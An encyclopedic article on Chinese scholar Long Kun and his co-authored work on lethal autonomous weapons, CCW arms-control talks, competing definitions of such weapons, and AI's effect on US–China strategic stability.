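# Long Kun on lethal autonomous weapons, military AI and arms control

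## Long Kun's career, co-authors and subject

Long Kun (龙坤) is a Chinese researcher who writes about military artificial intelligence and about arms control for lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). These weapons can select and attack human targets without human intervention, though states dispute the exact definition. Long trained at the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), a Chinese military university, and has published in Chinese journals since 2017. All of his known works on these subjects have at least one co-author. He wrote his main arms-control papers with Xu Nengwu (徐能武). He wrote with Zhu Qichao (朱启超) about algorithmic warfare and the American debate on autonomous weapons.

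### Posts and co-authors

The earliest firm evidence of Long's position is the author note to Zhu and Long (2019), *自主武器如何变革未来战争* ("How autonomous weapons will transform future war"), a review of an American book. The note lists him as a master's student in NUDT's College of Arts and Sciences and an intern researcher at the university's think tank on defence science and technology strategy. By the time of his 2020 paper on LAWS, he was a doctoral student at NUDT.

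NUDT is in Changsha, in the southern province of Hunan, and reports to the Central Military Commission, which commands the Chinese armed forces. It is mainly an engineering school, best known abroad for its Tianhe supercomputers, but it also employs people who study strategy and international relations, and Long comes from that part of the university. The think tank where he interned monitors foreign military technology. In *美军人工智能技术发展态势* ("The development status of US military AI technology"), Yang, Liang and colleagues (2024), who all work at the think tank, reviewed American plans, project funding and research output, and concluded that the US military still had a relative lead in top-level and original results.

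Zhu was much more senior than Long in 2019. He directed NUDT's Institute of National Security and Military Strategy and was a researcher at the same think tank. Xu, a scholar of international relations at NUDT, had published on LAWS and arms control with Ge Hongchang in 2018, before the first known paper by Xu and Long. Long therefore joined work on arms control that Xu had already begun, and their joint writing can't safely be credited to either of them alone.

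A 2018 project of the Chinese military's international cooperation office funded the 2020 paper on LAWS. This suggests that somebody in the armed forces wanted a study of the subject, but it doesn't show that the armed forces adopted the paper's conclusions. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, a study of 140 Chinese articles, is similarly cautious about the whole literature. It notes that most of the authors work at military institutes, universities and companies, and that their articles offer insight into the military's official stance but don't represent it.

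Long's later career is harder to follow. In June, Long, Wen and colleagues (2024) listed two institutions in *拜登政府国防科技战略评析* ("Evaluation of the Biden administration's defence science and technology strategy"): first the College of National Security at the National Defence University in Beijing, a separate military university, and then a college of NUDT. In December, Si, Long and Xu (2024) listed the same two in the opposite order in *美国军事人工智能战略的调整* ("The adjustment of US military AI strategy"). Neither list matches names to institutions. Long is first author of the June paper and second author of the December one, so if the institutions follow the author order, which is likely but not certain, he was at the National Defence University both times. Even then, it is unclear whether he was a student or on the staff.

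Many people can share a short Chinese name, so the papers credited to Long Kun could be by different people. In a footnote to their review, Zhu and Long refer to Xu and Long's 2019 paper on the UN talks as their own. Zhu did not write that paper, so the Long who co-wrote the review must be the one who writes with Xu. Xu is again listed with a Long Kun in December 2024. The June 2024 paper has no co-author who connects it to the others, but it came out in the same journal, on a closely related subject, from the same two universities. The evidence is weakest for a 2021 article on AI and military security, because *The US Factor* gives only initials, "Li, W. and Long, K.", though the subject fits him well.

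### How LAWS came before the United Nations

The UN first took up these weapons as a matter of human rights. In 2013 Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, presented a report on robots that could kill without a human decision and urged states to suspend work on them. No government acted on this immediately. Angela Kane, then the UN's High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, recalls meeting Heyns shortly afterwards and raising the report repeatedly with member states. She wanted to move the discussion from the General Assembly's Third Committee (human rights) to its First Committee (disarmament and international security). Sixteen countries then spoke in the First Committee in favour of discussing the weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW).

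The CCW is a UN treaty of 1981 that restricts particular conventional weapons through added protocols, one of which bans blinding lasers. Sauer, in *Stepping back from the brink*, describes its targets as weapons that cause combatants unnecessary or unjustifiable suffering or that affect civilians indiscriminately. Autonomy fits this scheme awkwardly because, as Zhu and Long observe, it concerns the decision to attack and not the mechanism of harm. A blinding laser injures people in a particular way, but an autonomous system may fire an ordinary missile. Diplomats therefore have to define a relationship between a person and a machine before they can restrict it, which partly explains why they have spent so many years on definitions.

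States held informal meetings on LAWS under the CCW from 2014 to 2016. An open-ended Group of Governmental Experts has led the talks since 2017, according to Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin's *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*. Despite the group's name, its "experts" are mostly national delegations, and "open-ended" means that any state in the treaty may take part. The group discusses what counts as a LAWS, how international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict) applies to it and whether new rules are needed. It works by consensus, so one objecting state can hold up a text.

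In 2019 the treaty's members affirmed eleven guiding principles. Sauer notes that in November of that year they instructed the group for the first time to produce a specific outcome. Long's two arms-control papers with Xu date from 2019 and 2020, as the talks were moving from discussion towards drafting.

The drafting has been slow. The Singapore research school RSIS observed both of the group's 2025 sessions, in March and September, and still described it as the primary international forum on LAWS in *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025). The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* reports that delegates at those sessions worked on elements of a possible instrument without deciding in advance whether it would be binding, and that they were seriously divided as they carried that work into the treaty's Seventh Review Conference in 2026.

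### Works from 2017 to 2024

Long began publishing when military AI had suddenly become a popular subject in China. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* traces Chinese articles on military AI back to 1988 but finds minimal interest until 2015. Two American developments then caught Chinese defence writers' attention. One was the "Third Offset", a strategy that the US defence secretary announced in late 2014 and that many Chinese strategists read as a plan to use AI to keep America's military lead. The other was the 2016 victory of AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, over a champion of the board game Go. In July 2017 China's government issued a national AI plan that included military uses. Long's paper on algorithmic warfare is from the same year.

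| Year | Work | Co-authors |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Paper on algorithmic warfare, the use of AI and data processing in combat | Zhu Qichao |
| 2019 | Chinese translation of *Army of None*, Paul Scharre's book on autonomous weapons | Zhu Qichao, Wang Shu |
| 2019 | Review of *Army of None* | Zhu Qichao |
| 2019 | Paper on the main disputes and trends in the CCW debate on LAWS | Xu Nengwu |
| 2020 | Paper on arms control for LAWS, with a proposal to ban only the fully autonomous kind | Xu Nengwu |
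| 2021 | Article on the opportunities and challenges that AI brings to military security | Li W. |
| June 2024 | Paper on the Biden administration's defence science and technology strategy | Wen Lihao, Xie Yiming, Yang Aihua |
| December 2024 | Paper on the US Defense Department's new AI strategy and its effects on China | Si Menghan, Xu Nengwu |

Only two of these papers, both written with Xu, are about arms control in the strict sense. The 2024 papers are of a type common in Chinese policy journals, which examines the motives and likely effects of a new American document and ends with advice for China. Long and colleagues recommend self-reliance in science and technology together with more international cooperation. Si and colleagues expect the new Pentagon strategy to intensify an AI arms race, and offer their analysis as a reference for China's military use of AI and its work on AI safety.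 Judging by these papers, Long's attention had moved from the treaty talks to American military policy, though he may well have kept his interest in LAWS.

### *Army of None* and the three grades of autonomy

The terms Long uses to discuss these weapons owe a good deal to the book he helped translate. Its author, Paul Scharre, served as a US Army Ranger in Afghanistan and later as a civil-affairs specialist in Iraq. He joined the Pentagon's policy office in 2008 and led the working group that drafted Directive 3000.09, the 2012 American policy on autonomy in weapons. In 2013 he left for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Zhu, Wang Shu and Long published their translation in 2019 with World Affairs Press in Beijing. A classification close to the Pentagon's reached Chinese readers through a military university, and two of the three translators were themselves writing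 about these weapons. Zhu and Long complain of American bias in parts of the book but call its classification concise and clear.

Scharre separates three things that people tend to confuse when they call a machine autonomous: the task it performs, its relationship to a human, and the sophistication of its decision-making. Sophistication increases from an old thermostat, which reacts to a single threshold, to a programmable thermostat, to a driverless car, whose passenger only chooses the destination. The three grades of autonomy depend only on the machine's relationship to a human, not on its sophistication.

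Scharre defines them using the "OODA loop" of John Boyd, an American fighter pilot and theorist who described combat as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Boyd thought that the side that completes the cycle faster and more accurately is more likely to win.

A semi-autonomous weapon performs part of the cycle and then waits for a human to authorise the next step, so the human is "in the loop". Zhu and Long give the example of a precision-guided munition, which steers itself to a target that a person has chosen.

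A supervised autonomous weapon can observe, decide and act by itself while a person "on the loop" watches and can step in. An example is Aegis, the US Navy's ship-defence system, which in automatic mode can engage incoming missiles under its crew's supervision.

A fully autonomous weapon completes the cycle with the human "out of the loop". Zhu and Long cite the Harpy, an Israeli drone that flies over an area searching for enemy radars and dives onto one when it finds it, without anyone approving the particular target. The Harpy is fully autonomous, but because it targets equipment, it is not clearly a LAWS if that term means a weapon that selects human targets. It is also fairly old and simple, which shows that full autonomy depends little on advanced AI.

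Armies have practical reasons to give weapons more autonomy. A single remotely piloted Predator drone needs dozens of people to fly it and analyse its data, and greater autonomy would cut that number. When many missiles arrive at once, a crew that had to approve each shot might be too slow to survive, which is the argument for supervised systems like Aegis. A fully autonomous weapon can also keep operating when an enemy jams the radio link, which would make a weapon that depends on human instructions useless.

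Keeping a human on the loop does not guarantee against error. Scharre's book describes two accidents in which people were in a position to prevent the shot. In Iraq in 2003, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down an allied Tornado aircraft after mistaking it for a missile that homes in on radar. Scharre attributes this to excessive trust in the machine. In 1988, the US warship *Vincennes*, which carried Aegis, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The crew had mistaken the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter, and Scharre finds that they trusted their automated system too little.

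Zhu and Long report the definition of an autonomous weapon inconsistently, which matters for arms control. They first define it as a weapon that can search for a target, decide to attack it and carry out the attack by itself. They then divide autonomous weapons into all three grades, including semi-autonomous weapons, which by definition stop and wait for a human. A ban on "autonomous weapons" would cover the Harpy and probably Aegis under the first definition, but under the second it would cover every guided missile in service, and no major military power would sign it. In the 2020 paper Xu and Long avoid the problem by proposing to ban only fully autonomous lethal weapons.

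## The proposal to ban only fully autonomous lethal weapons

In their 2020 paper, Long and Xu propose a treaty that would ban only lethal weapons free of all human control. A year earlier, in the Chinese journal 国际安全研究 (*Journal of International Security Studies*), Xu and Long had examined what delegations were arguing about at the CCW talks and where the talks were heading. The 2020 paper also aims to design a treaty for every state and to advise China on how to negotiate one. These aims conflict, and the paper is least consistent where its advice to China undermines the treaty's design.

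### Why the talks had achieved so little

Long and Xu name five obstacles, one of which is that states have not agreed on a definition of LAWS. Some would count weapons already in service, while others mean machines that nobody has built. Until they agree, a government can publicly support a ban while defining the term so that it gives up nothing.

The major military powers are also unwilling to negotiate new law. France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States explicitly rejected any move to do so at the CCW meeting of April 2018, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018), a coalition of non-governmental organisations. In their review of Scharre's book, Zhu and Long explain that this matters because military powers led most successful arms bans, whereas non-governmental groups were leading the push for this one.

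Governments are also tempted by weapons that react faster than a person and keep working without a radio link, and each fears that a rival will get them first. Long and Xu look mainly at the United States on this point, but China is tempted too. Elsa Kania's *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation* (2020) describes significant investment by the Chinese military and defence industry in robotics, swarms and machine learning.

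The fourth obstacle is unclear responsibility. If an autonomous weapon kills civilians by mistake, it may be impossible to show that any particular person committed a crime. Zhu and Long call this an "accountability gap." They say it denies victims' families the chance to see anyone punished, and may make killing more casual because nobody expects to be held responsible.

Verification, or checking that other parties comply, may be the hardest of the five. Long and Xu point out that the software behind these weapons can be copied and hidden in civilian products. Inspectors can count missiles and measure launch tubes, but a drone that needs human approval to fire may look exactly like one that doesn't. The difference could be a short piece of code, which a state could install just before a war. Export controls wouldn't help much either. Zhu and Long note that software can be sent across borders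 instantly and that the technical knowledge is so easy to get that even high-school students can build robots.

### The treaty they propose

Long and Xu start from the principle that a human must decide on every lethal attack. The legal argument for this is strong, because the law of armed conflict places its duties on people, and if no person decides, it is hard to say who is obeying the law. The International Committee of the Red Cross (2016) states in its *Views on Autonomous Weapon Systems* that fighters cannot transfer their legal duties to a machine.

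The paper then relies on four rules of that law:

- Distinction requires attackers to tell military targets from civilians. Zhu and Long accept that neural networks have some advantage in recognising military objects, as long as nobody is hiding them or trying to fool the sensor. People are harder, since soldiers, police, insurgents and civilians may all be in the same street.
- Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm it is likely to cause would be excessive for the military gain. In space or the deep sea there are few civilians to harm. In a city someone has to weigh lives against military advantage, and Zhu and Long found no AI that could do this in 2019.
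- Precaution requires attackers to take every feasible step to spare civilians, which depends on the circumstances and on what weapons they have.
- The protection of people who are out of the fight covers prisoners, those who surrender and those too badly wounded to resist. A machine might recognise a prisoner, but it would struggle to tell a real surrender from a trick.

This part of the case would weaken if machines became better than soldiers at all four tasks. Zhu and Long leave open whether that could happen.

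The Martens clause doesn't have this weakness. It dates from the Hague Convention of 1899 and holds that where no treaty rule applies, people are still protected by "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Long and Xu can use it to object to a machine deciding to kill even if the machine makes few mistakes. But the clause is vague. Zhu and Long report Scharre's view that public conscience is a fragile basis for arms control, because there is no fixed standard for it, it is hard to measure, and people's answers can depend on what they have been led to assume.

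Long and Xu also want states to carry out legal reviews of new weapons. Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions already requires the Protocol's parties to check whether international law would prohibit a weapon they are developing or acquiring. The Red Cross supports these reviews but finds that few states carry them out and that there are no standard methods for testing autonomous systems. If a weapon chooses its own targets, reviewers must also be confident that it can apply the rules on targeting, which means predicting its behaviour in places where nobody has tried it. Each government also reviews its own weapons, so rivals must rely on that government's account of the result.

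For this reason, a treaty has to do what national reviews can't. Long and Xu propose a new CCW protocol that would ban only lethal weapons free of all human control. The strongest argument for this is that the major powers would give up only the weapons they have least reason to want. They could keep guided missiles and ship defences, and few commanders want a weapon they can't control. There is also a precedent under the CCW, since states banned blinding lasers in 1995, before any army had used them widely.

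Responsibility would follow the chain of command, so the commander who orders an attack would answer for it. The Red Cross gives this some support, since it says a commander who sends out a weapon knowing that its effects are unpredictable may be criminally reckless, while a programmer usually can't know where the weapon will be used or what crime might result. The state is responsible for unlawful acts by its forces in either case. But the Red Cross also warns that unpredictable behaviour makes it harder to prove the knowledge or intent that a war crime requires, so the responsible commander may be hard to convict.

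Long and Xu propose that states first deal with autonomous nuclear weapons. An unauthorised launch would be a catastrophe for the launching country as well as its target. Because few countries have nuclear weapons, an agreement would need far fewer willing governments than a general ban.

Liu Yangyue, also at NUDT, was more doubtful about binding rules. In *Autonomous Weapons in the Context of Global Security Governance*, he argues that moral concern is the main force behind the campaign, while the military incentives to build these weapons remain strong. He sees little prospect of a concrete control regime and prefers non-binding norms, or "soft law". Long and Xu respond to the same incentives by proposing a narrower ban that would still be binding.

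Even so, their principle covers more weapons than their ban does. If a supervised autonomous weapon kills people while its crew only watches, there may have been no human decision to make that attack, yet the ban wouldn't apply. One way to reconcile the two is to count switching the system on as the human decision. The Red Cross asks whether it is enough to program a weapon and choose where to deploy it, or whether a person must judge each attack. *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), a glossary from CISS, a security centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, takes the stricter view. It interprets "meaningful human control" as human confirmation at critical points, including just before a strike.

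### The advice to China

Long and Xu advise China to define LAWS narrowly, protect civilian AI research and prepare for arms control to fail. Their concern for civilian research follows from their account of verification. If weapons and commercial products use the same software, a loosely worded treaty could restrict both, and a country with a large AI industry would have a lot to lose.

Long and Xu base their warning about failure on the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The United States left the treaty in August 2019. Long and Xu reason that it might leave a treaty on autonomous weapons too, so China should negotiate without making its security depend on the result.

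The example is fair, since any great power can leave a treaty it no longer likes. But the United States left after accusing Russia of building a forbidden missile, and American officials also complained that China, which had never joined, could build as many as it wanted. The INF case therefore also suggests that cheating and rivals outside a treaty can undermine it. The parties couldn't agree on whether a missile's range exceeded the limit, and it would probably be harder to agree on whether a drone's software leaves room for a human decision.

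Preparing for failure also has a drawback. If China develops the technology as a precaution, other states can't easily tell whether it plans to break the treaty, and they have a reason to do the same.

### China's official definition

The advice to define LAWS narrowly was already close to official policy. On 13 April 2018 China's delegation in Geneva announced that it wanted to negotiate a CCW protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. It told the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots that it did not support a ban on developing or producing them. The protocol on blinding lasers, which China had named as a model in 2016, similarly bans their use and transfer but not their development.

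China's position paper for the same meeting gave LAWS five features, and Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, a record of the talks by a disarmament group, shows the delegation proposing them for any definition:

1. Lethality: the weapon carries enough payload to kill.
2. Full autonomy: no human intervenes or has control at any point in the task.
3. Impossibility of termination: nobody can stop the weapon once it has started.
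4. Indiscriminate effect: it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
5. Evolution: it learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what humans expected.

Kania (2018), in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, shows that this narrow wording would exclude a highly autonomous weapon if it had a shutdown mechanism or could tell legitimate targets from illegitimate ones. The Chinese military's 2011 dictionary defined a much broader term, "artificial intelligence weapon", as a weapon that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy targets automatically. Kania suspects that the narrow wording lets China side with supporters of a ban while keeping its options open. She also doubts that the Chinese military would use fully autonomous weapons, because its commanders value central control and hesitate to give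 even human subordinates much freedom.

The fourth feature would also limit the ban to indiscriminate machines. The law of armed conflict already forbids attacks that make no distinction between soldiers and civilians, so such a ban would add little to it.

China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) still uses the five features to identify "unacceptable" weapons and suggests prohibiting systems that have all five. "Acceptable" weapons may be highly autonomous, but people must be able to suspend them at any time. Each country would decide how to regulate these. Qiao-Franco and Bode (2023), in *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction*, also find that China repeatedly supports a legal ban while promoting a narrow understanding of what the ban would cover.

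### The Harpy under three definitions

Long and Xu praise the Red Cross's definition, which is much broader than China's. It covers any weapon that can select and attack targets without human intervention. "Selecting" includes searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking a target. The Red Cross chose a definition that includes some existing weapons because experience with them can inform the debate about new ones. Meeting the definition doesn't make a weapon illegal.

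Long and Xu make a different recommendation when they discuss China's interests. They would ban only weapons that are lethal, operate without any human control, and cannot be stopped once started. The choice of criteria matters a great deal for weapons such as the Harpy, the radar-hunting drone that Zhu and Long gave as their example of a fully autonomous weapon.

The Red Cross definition clearly covers the Harpy, a loitering munition. IAI's *HARPY* (2025), a brochure from the Israeli manufacturer, calls it "fully autonomous". Its operators can launch it without knowing where the target is. The Red Cross lists loitering munitions among the weapons that have unusual freedom in where and when they attack.

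It is unclear whether the Harpy has all three of Long and Xu's features. Its explosive warhead could kill a radar's crew, so it is lethal if judged by its payload, but it may not qualify if a lethal weapon has to select human targets, because it looks for equipment. It operates without human control after launch, but a person decides to launch it, and a government could argue that this decision is part of the task. IAI sells it as "fire and forget", which suggests that nobody can call it back, though the phrase strictly means only that nobody has to guide it. If the manufacturer added a radio link for cancelling the attack, the Harpy would no longer have the third feature, even if an enemy could jam the link or the operators had no time to use it.

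China's five features exclude it. The Harpy doesn't learn, and it isn't indiscriminate in China's sense, because it looks for radar signals and ignores everything else. (It can't tell whether a radar stands in a desert or beside a school, so it does attack regardless of some conditions. But the Chinese wording requires it to disregard targets as well.)

| Feature | Red Cross | Long and Xu | China | Does the Harpy have it? |
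|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selects and attacks targets without human intervention | Required | Required | Required | Yes |
| Lethal | Not required | Required | Required | Yes by its warhead; doubtful by its target |
| No human control during the whole task | Not required | Required | Required | Yes, if the task begins after launch |
| Impossible to stop | Not required | Required | Required | Probably |
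| Indiscriminate | Not required | Not required | Required | No |
| Learns beyond human expectations | Not required | Not required | Required | No |
| **Is the Harpy covered?** | **Yes** | **Uncertain** | **No** | |

If nobody can recall a Harpy, it doesn't fit China's 2022 "acceptable" category either, since people must be able to suspend weapons in that category at any time. It would fall between the weapons China wants to prohibit and those it wants to regulate. This matters in practice because China is among the countries that have bought the Harpy.

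Long and Xu could reasonably argue that the Red Cross definition is useful for study and a narrower one for a ban, since the Red Cross offers its definition as a starting point for discussion. But that doesn't justify the condition that the weapon can't be stopped. Their own principle is that a human must decide on the attack, and a weapon that chooses and kills a person by itself violates it even if the weapon can be stopped.

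### Research and verification

The 2020 paper is stricter than Chinese policy on one point. Long and Xu would ban the development of fully autonomous lethal weapons, while the Chinese delegation in 2018 would ban only their use. Yet Long and Xu also warn against hasty bans on research. Their two positions are compatible if "research" means general work on AI and "development" means building a weapon, and that distinction may be clear enough at a civilian university.

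The line between research and weapons development is much less clear in a military laboratory. On the day China proposed its ban in Geneva, its air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms, which was also meant to explore new ideas for combat. An organiser could call that research, but a foreign government could reasonably call it weapons development. A treaty would need a test to distinguish them, such as whether the work includes target selection or a warhead, and Long and Xu don't offer one.

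They also call for binding verification without explaining how it would work, even though they had listed verification among the obstacles. To verify a ban on development, inspectors would have to enter laboratories and examine software that governments regard as secret. Verifying a ban on use would be less intrusive, but inspectors may not be able to tell from a drone's wreckage whether anyone approved its last attack. The narrow definition makes verification harder, because to prove that a weapon falls under the ban, inspectors would have to show that there is no stop command anywhere in the system. The accused state could add one by updating the software before they arrived.

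China's two extra features would be even harder to check. Inspectors would need to know what a weapon's designers expected it to learn before they could tell whether it had exceeded those expectations. The 2022 working paper encourages "more specific evaluation criteria" for autonomy and evolution but doesn't provide them.

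## Military AI, strategic stability and US–China rivalry

Governments are more willing to give up a weapon if they think it makes war more likely. According to Zhu and Long, Scharre surveyed past arms control and found that successful agreements covered either weapons whose cruelty outweighed their military value, such as landmines, or weapons that threatened strategic stability, such as nuclear and chemical arms. The stability argument against autonomous weapons depends on how rival powers would behave if they had these weapons, not on whether a machine can tell a soldier from a civilian.

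Strategists developed the idea of strategic stability for nuclear weapons. Zhu and Long define it as a condition that preserves an existing peace, and divide it into two parts. First-strike stability exists when neither side dares to attack because it can't destroy the other's ability to retaliate and couldn't bear the retaliation. Crisis stability concerns whether, once a confrontation has begun, leaders have time to think and can still stop their own forces. Two countries with well-hidden missiles could have high first-strike stability and still go to war after a false alarm.

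### How autonomous weapons could affect the risk of war

Some scholars think that drone swarms favour the attacker and make it easier to start a war. Scharre replies that they overlook the defender, who can also have swarms, so the balance between attack and defence need not change. This is a fair correction, but it shows only that swarms might not favour the attacker. If swarms are better at destroying missile launchers than at protecting them, both sides will have a reason to shoot first even when both have swarms.

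Fully autonomous weapons could remove one reason for a surprise attack. An army that controls its weapons by radio depends on satellites and other communications, which makes those systems tempting targets at the start of a war. If the weapons work without a radio link, an enemy gains less by attacking the satellites. The proposal that Long and Xu published a year later would give up this benefit, because it would ban those weapons and leave armies with ones that people supervise from a distance, over links that an enemy has reason to cut. The benefit is limited, though, because armies also use satellites to find targets and to warn of missile launches.

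Weapons that work without a communications link make a surprise attack less attractive, but they may also be impossible to call back, which would make a crisis harder to stop. Scharre gives the example of the Battle of New Orleans, which British and American troops fought in January 1815 because they hadn't heard that their negotiators had signed a peace treaty in Europe two weeks earlier. (Zhu and Long say 2,000 soldiers were killed, but most of the casualties were wounded or captured.) Leaders who wanted to end a war fought with autonomous weapons might likewise be unable to stop them in time.

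Speed adds to this danger because machines that react faster than people leave leaders less time to decide, and hurried leaders are more likely to escalate unnecessarily. Scharre's extreme case is a "flash war", an idea he bases on two accidents in the American stock market. In the Flash Crash of 2010, automated trading helped send share prices plunging and back up again within minutes. In 2012, faulty trading software cost the broker Knight Capital more than $400 million in under an hour. He worries most about cyberspace, where programs can attack and respond within microseconds because nothing has to travel physically, and the damage may be done before anyone notices. Nobody can halt two hostile armies the way a stock exchange can suspend trading.

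Software also fails in ways that are hard to foresee. More code means more errors and more openings for hackers, and an opponent can fool a neural network with inputs that wouldn't fool a person. Scharre looks at two military systems with unusually good safety records, the US Navy's submarine safety programme and Aegis, and attributes their reliability to human intervention. He wants a person to act as a "circuit breaker", which is possible only if the fighting is slow enough for them to follow.

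Scharre argues that unpredictable machines might keep the peace, because leaders on both sides may be more careful about getting into a crisis if they think autonomous weapons could do anything. Zhu and Long call this the "mad robot theory". The problem, as Scharre acknowledges, is that a machine understands neither the consequences of its actions nor what its own leaders intend. During the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev warned Kennedy against pulling on the two ends of a rope until the knot was too tight to untie. Both men could see the danger and stop pulling, but an autonomous weapon would carry on. The theory also requires leaders to distrust their machines, when people may instead trust them too much, as the Patriot crew in Iraq did.

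It isn't always clear how much of this Zhu and Long believe. They credit the arguments about swarms and mad robots to Scharre, but they don't attribute the points about satellites and speed to anyone, so these could be their own views or part of the summary. They do say themselves that New Orleans is worth thinking about and that leaders' psychology matters a great deal in a crisis, citing the American political scientist Robert Jervis on how governments misread each other. They describe Scharre's discussion as open-ended and conclude that it is too early to tell whether autonomous weapons will strengthen or weaken stability.

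That was a sensible conclusion in 2019, but more evidence may not produce a single answer, because the arguments are about different weapons. A drone swarm with a human supervisor and a missile that nobody can recall could easily have opposite effects on stability.

### The security dilemma

The American political scientist John Herz introduced the term "security dilemma" in 1950. Xiao (2025), in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, describes it as a situation in which states make others less secure while pursuing their own security. No higher authority protects them, and they can't be sure of each other's intentions, so each arms itself and all end up less safe.

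Zhu and Long describe this process in their review, though they don't call it a security dilemma. They report Scharre's warning that the greatest danger in a race for autonomous weapons is each country's fear that another will have them first, which drives it to build its own. Scharre lists a South Korean sentry robot, the British Brimstone missile and a Russian combat robot called Platform-M among the signs of such a race.

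Software is easy to copy and hide, which Long and Xu treat as an obstacle to verification. This also makes the fear worse, because a country has to worry about many possible rivals, including ones with little industry, and a government that can't see what its rival has built will tend to prepare for the worst.

*The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* lists Li and Long's 2021 article on AI and military security among the Chinese works that expect AI to bring a third revolution in warfare, after gunpowder and nuclear weapons. In 2016, Hu Xiaofeng of China's National Defence University argued that China could catch up in mechanisation by buying equipment, but that if it fell behind in AI it might never catch up, because a war might leave it no time to do so. Li Hao and Du Yanbo, however, warned in 2022 that reforms based on a vague understanding of AI could bring "inefficiency,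 confusion, and disorder" to the Chinese military. Such caution was rare among the 140 Chinese articles in the study.

The same study shows how the dilemma works between China and the United States, each of which has acted on the belief that it is losing. Chinese authors mostly think that America is ahead, and American success makes them anxious and leads them to call for faster development. American politicians and newspapers often warn that China is winning, and these warnings helped persuade the Biden administration to restrict sales of advanced chips to China.

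Long's choice of subjects follows American developments closely. "Algorithmic warfare", the topic of his 2017 paper with Zhu, was an official American term that year, when the Pentagon set up an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team, better known as Project Maven, to analyse video automatically. His December 2024 paper, which warns about the new Pentagon strategy, illustrates the view from inside a security dilemma, in which one's own side is responding to a race that the other side caused.

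The 2019 review shows some of the distrust that would have to be overcome. Scharre worries that "rogue states", among which he counts Syria and Iraq, would ignore an arms-control agreement. Zhu and Long object to the label as a sign of American superiority, and they reject his description of China as moving towards a surveillance state. Scharre also forecasts that autonomous weapons will first strengthen the major military powers and later, as the technology spreads, help weaker countries. Zhu and Long's objection here is better. They say he doesn't explain how this would happen, which any government deciding whether to join a treaty would want to know.

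### Chinese research of 2025 and 2026

Some Chinese scholars have since taken a much firmer position. Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao (2025), in *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击* ("The impact of US military AI on China–US strategic stability"), argue that American military AI makes nuclear war more likely. China promises not to use nuclear weapons first, so its deterrent depends on having enough missiles left after an attack. Ding and Jiang fear that AI will help the United States find China's missile bases and submarines by combining data from satellites, drones and other sensors. American missile defences, which AI is also improving, could then stop many of the surviving missiles. An American president who believed this would be more tempted to strike first.

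Their evidence shows that the United States is working on these abilities, but not that it has them. They cite a 2018 report of a secret Pentagon programme to find hidden nuclear missiles, and researchers at the University of Missouri who trained a program to recognise suspected Chinese air-defence sites in satellite images. A fixed air-defence site is much easier to find than a moving launcher or a submarine, and a successful first strike would require finding nearly all the launchers and submarines at once. However, China could build more missiles without being sure that its existing ones are vulnerable.

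If Ding and Jiang are right about this technology, Scharre's point about swarms is not very reassuring. China having the same ability wouldn't help much, because two countries are in more danger when each can find the other's missiles than when neither can.

Ding and Jiang also doubt that human control of nuclear decisions is enough. American policy requires a person to approve any use of nuclear weapons, but they think the approval could become a formality. They cite work at Carnegie Mellon University that cut decision time from about twenty minutes to twenty seconds. They also cite operators of Lavender, an AI system that Israel used to select suspected targets in Gaza, who said they did little except approve its output. An AI system advising leaders in a nuclear crisis would have few past cases to learn from, and an enemy might feed it false radar signals. The danger here comes from leaders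 who trust their machines, which is almost the reverse of the mad robot theory.

They use the term "security dilemma", but their account of the arms race is one-sided. They say that the United States acts and China is forced to respond, for example with mobile missiles that are harder to find and destroy. They also argue that neither country can easily judge the other's intentions from its equipment, since a drone can scout or attack, and a missile defence can protect cities or intercept the missiles an enemy has left after being struck first. Yet they recommend that China improve its own military AI, including its warning and command systems, because this would give leaders more time and reduce false alarms, an argument American planners could also make for improving US systems.

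Su and Yuan (2023), in *Chinese thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control*, found Chinese publications on a wide range of uses for AI in nuclear forces, from analysing intelligence to giving launchers more autonomy. These publications don't prove that China is building such launchers, but they give American readers as much reason to worry as American articles give Ding and Jiang.

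Some Chinese scholars are less gloomy. Jia Zifang and Wang Dong (2020), in *人工智能技术对战争形态的影响及其战略意义* ("The influence of AI technology on the form of war and its strategic significance"), treat AI as a tool for processing data by explicit rules. They expect it to make individual weapons better and cheaper, let forces fight in decentralised networks, and speed up the cycle of observing and acting. They think this strengthens major powers' conventional deterrence without disturbing nuclear deterrence, and so helps to keep a fragile balance. Their disagreement with Ding and Jiang is largely about whether AI can find hidden nuclear forces. If it can't, Jia and Wang are probably right about nuclear deterrence, though a fast conventional war could still get out of control.

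Qi (2026), in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications*, is more even-handed than Ding and Jiang. He says that both countries fear falling behind and could "win the race but lose security". He worries most about the strategic level, where the weaker side might doubt that its nuclear forces would survive and feel pressure to use them before losing them. He thinks the rivalry is worse than a security dilemma because each country wants to protect what it has and also hopes that AI will change the balance in its favour.

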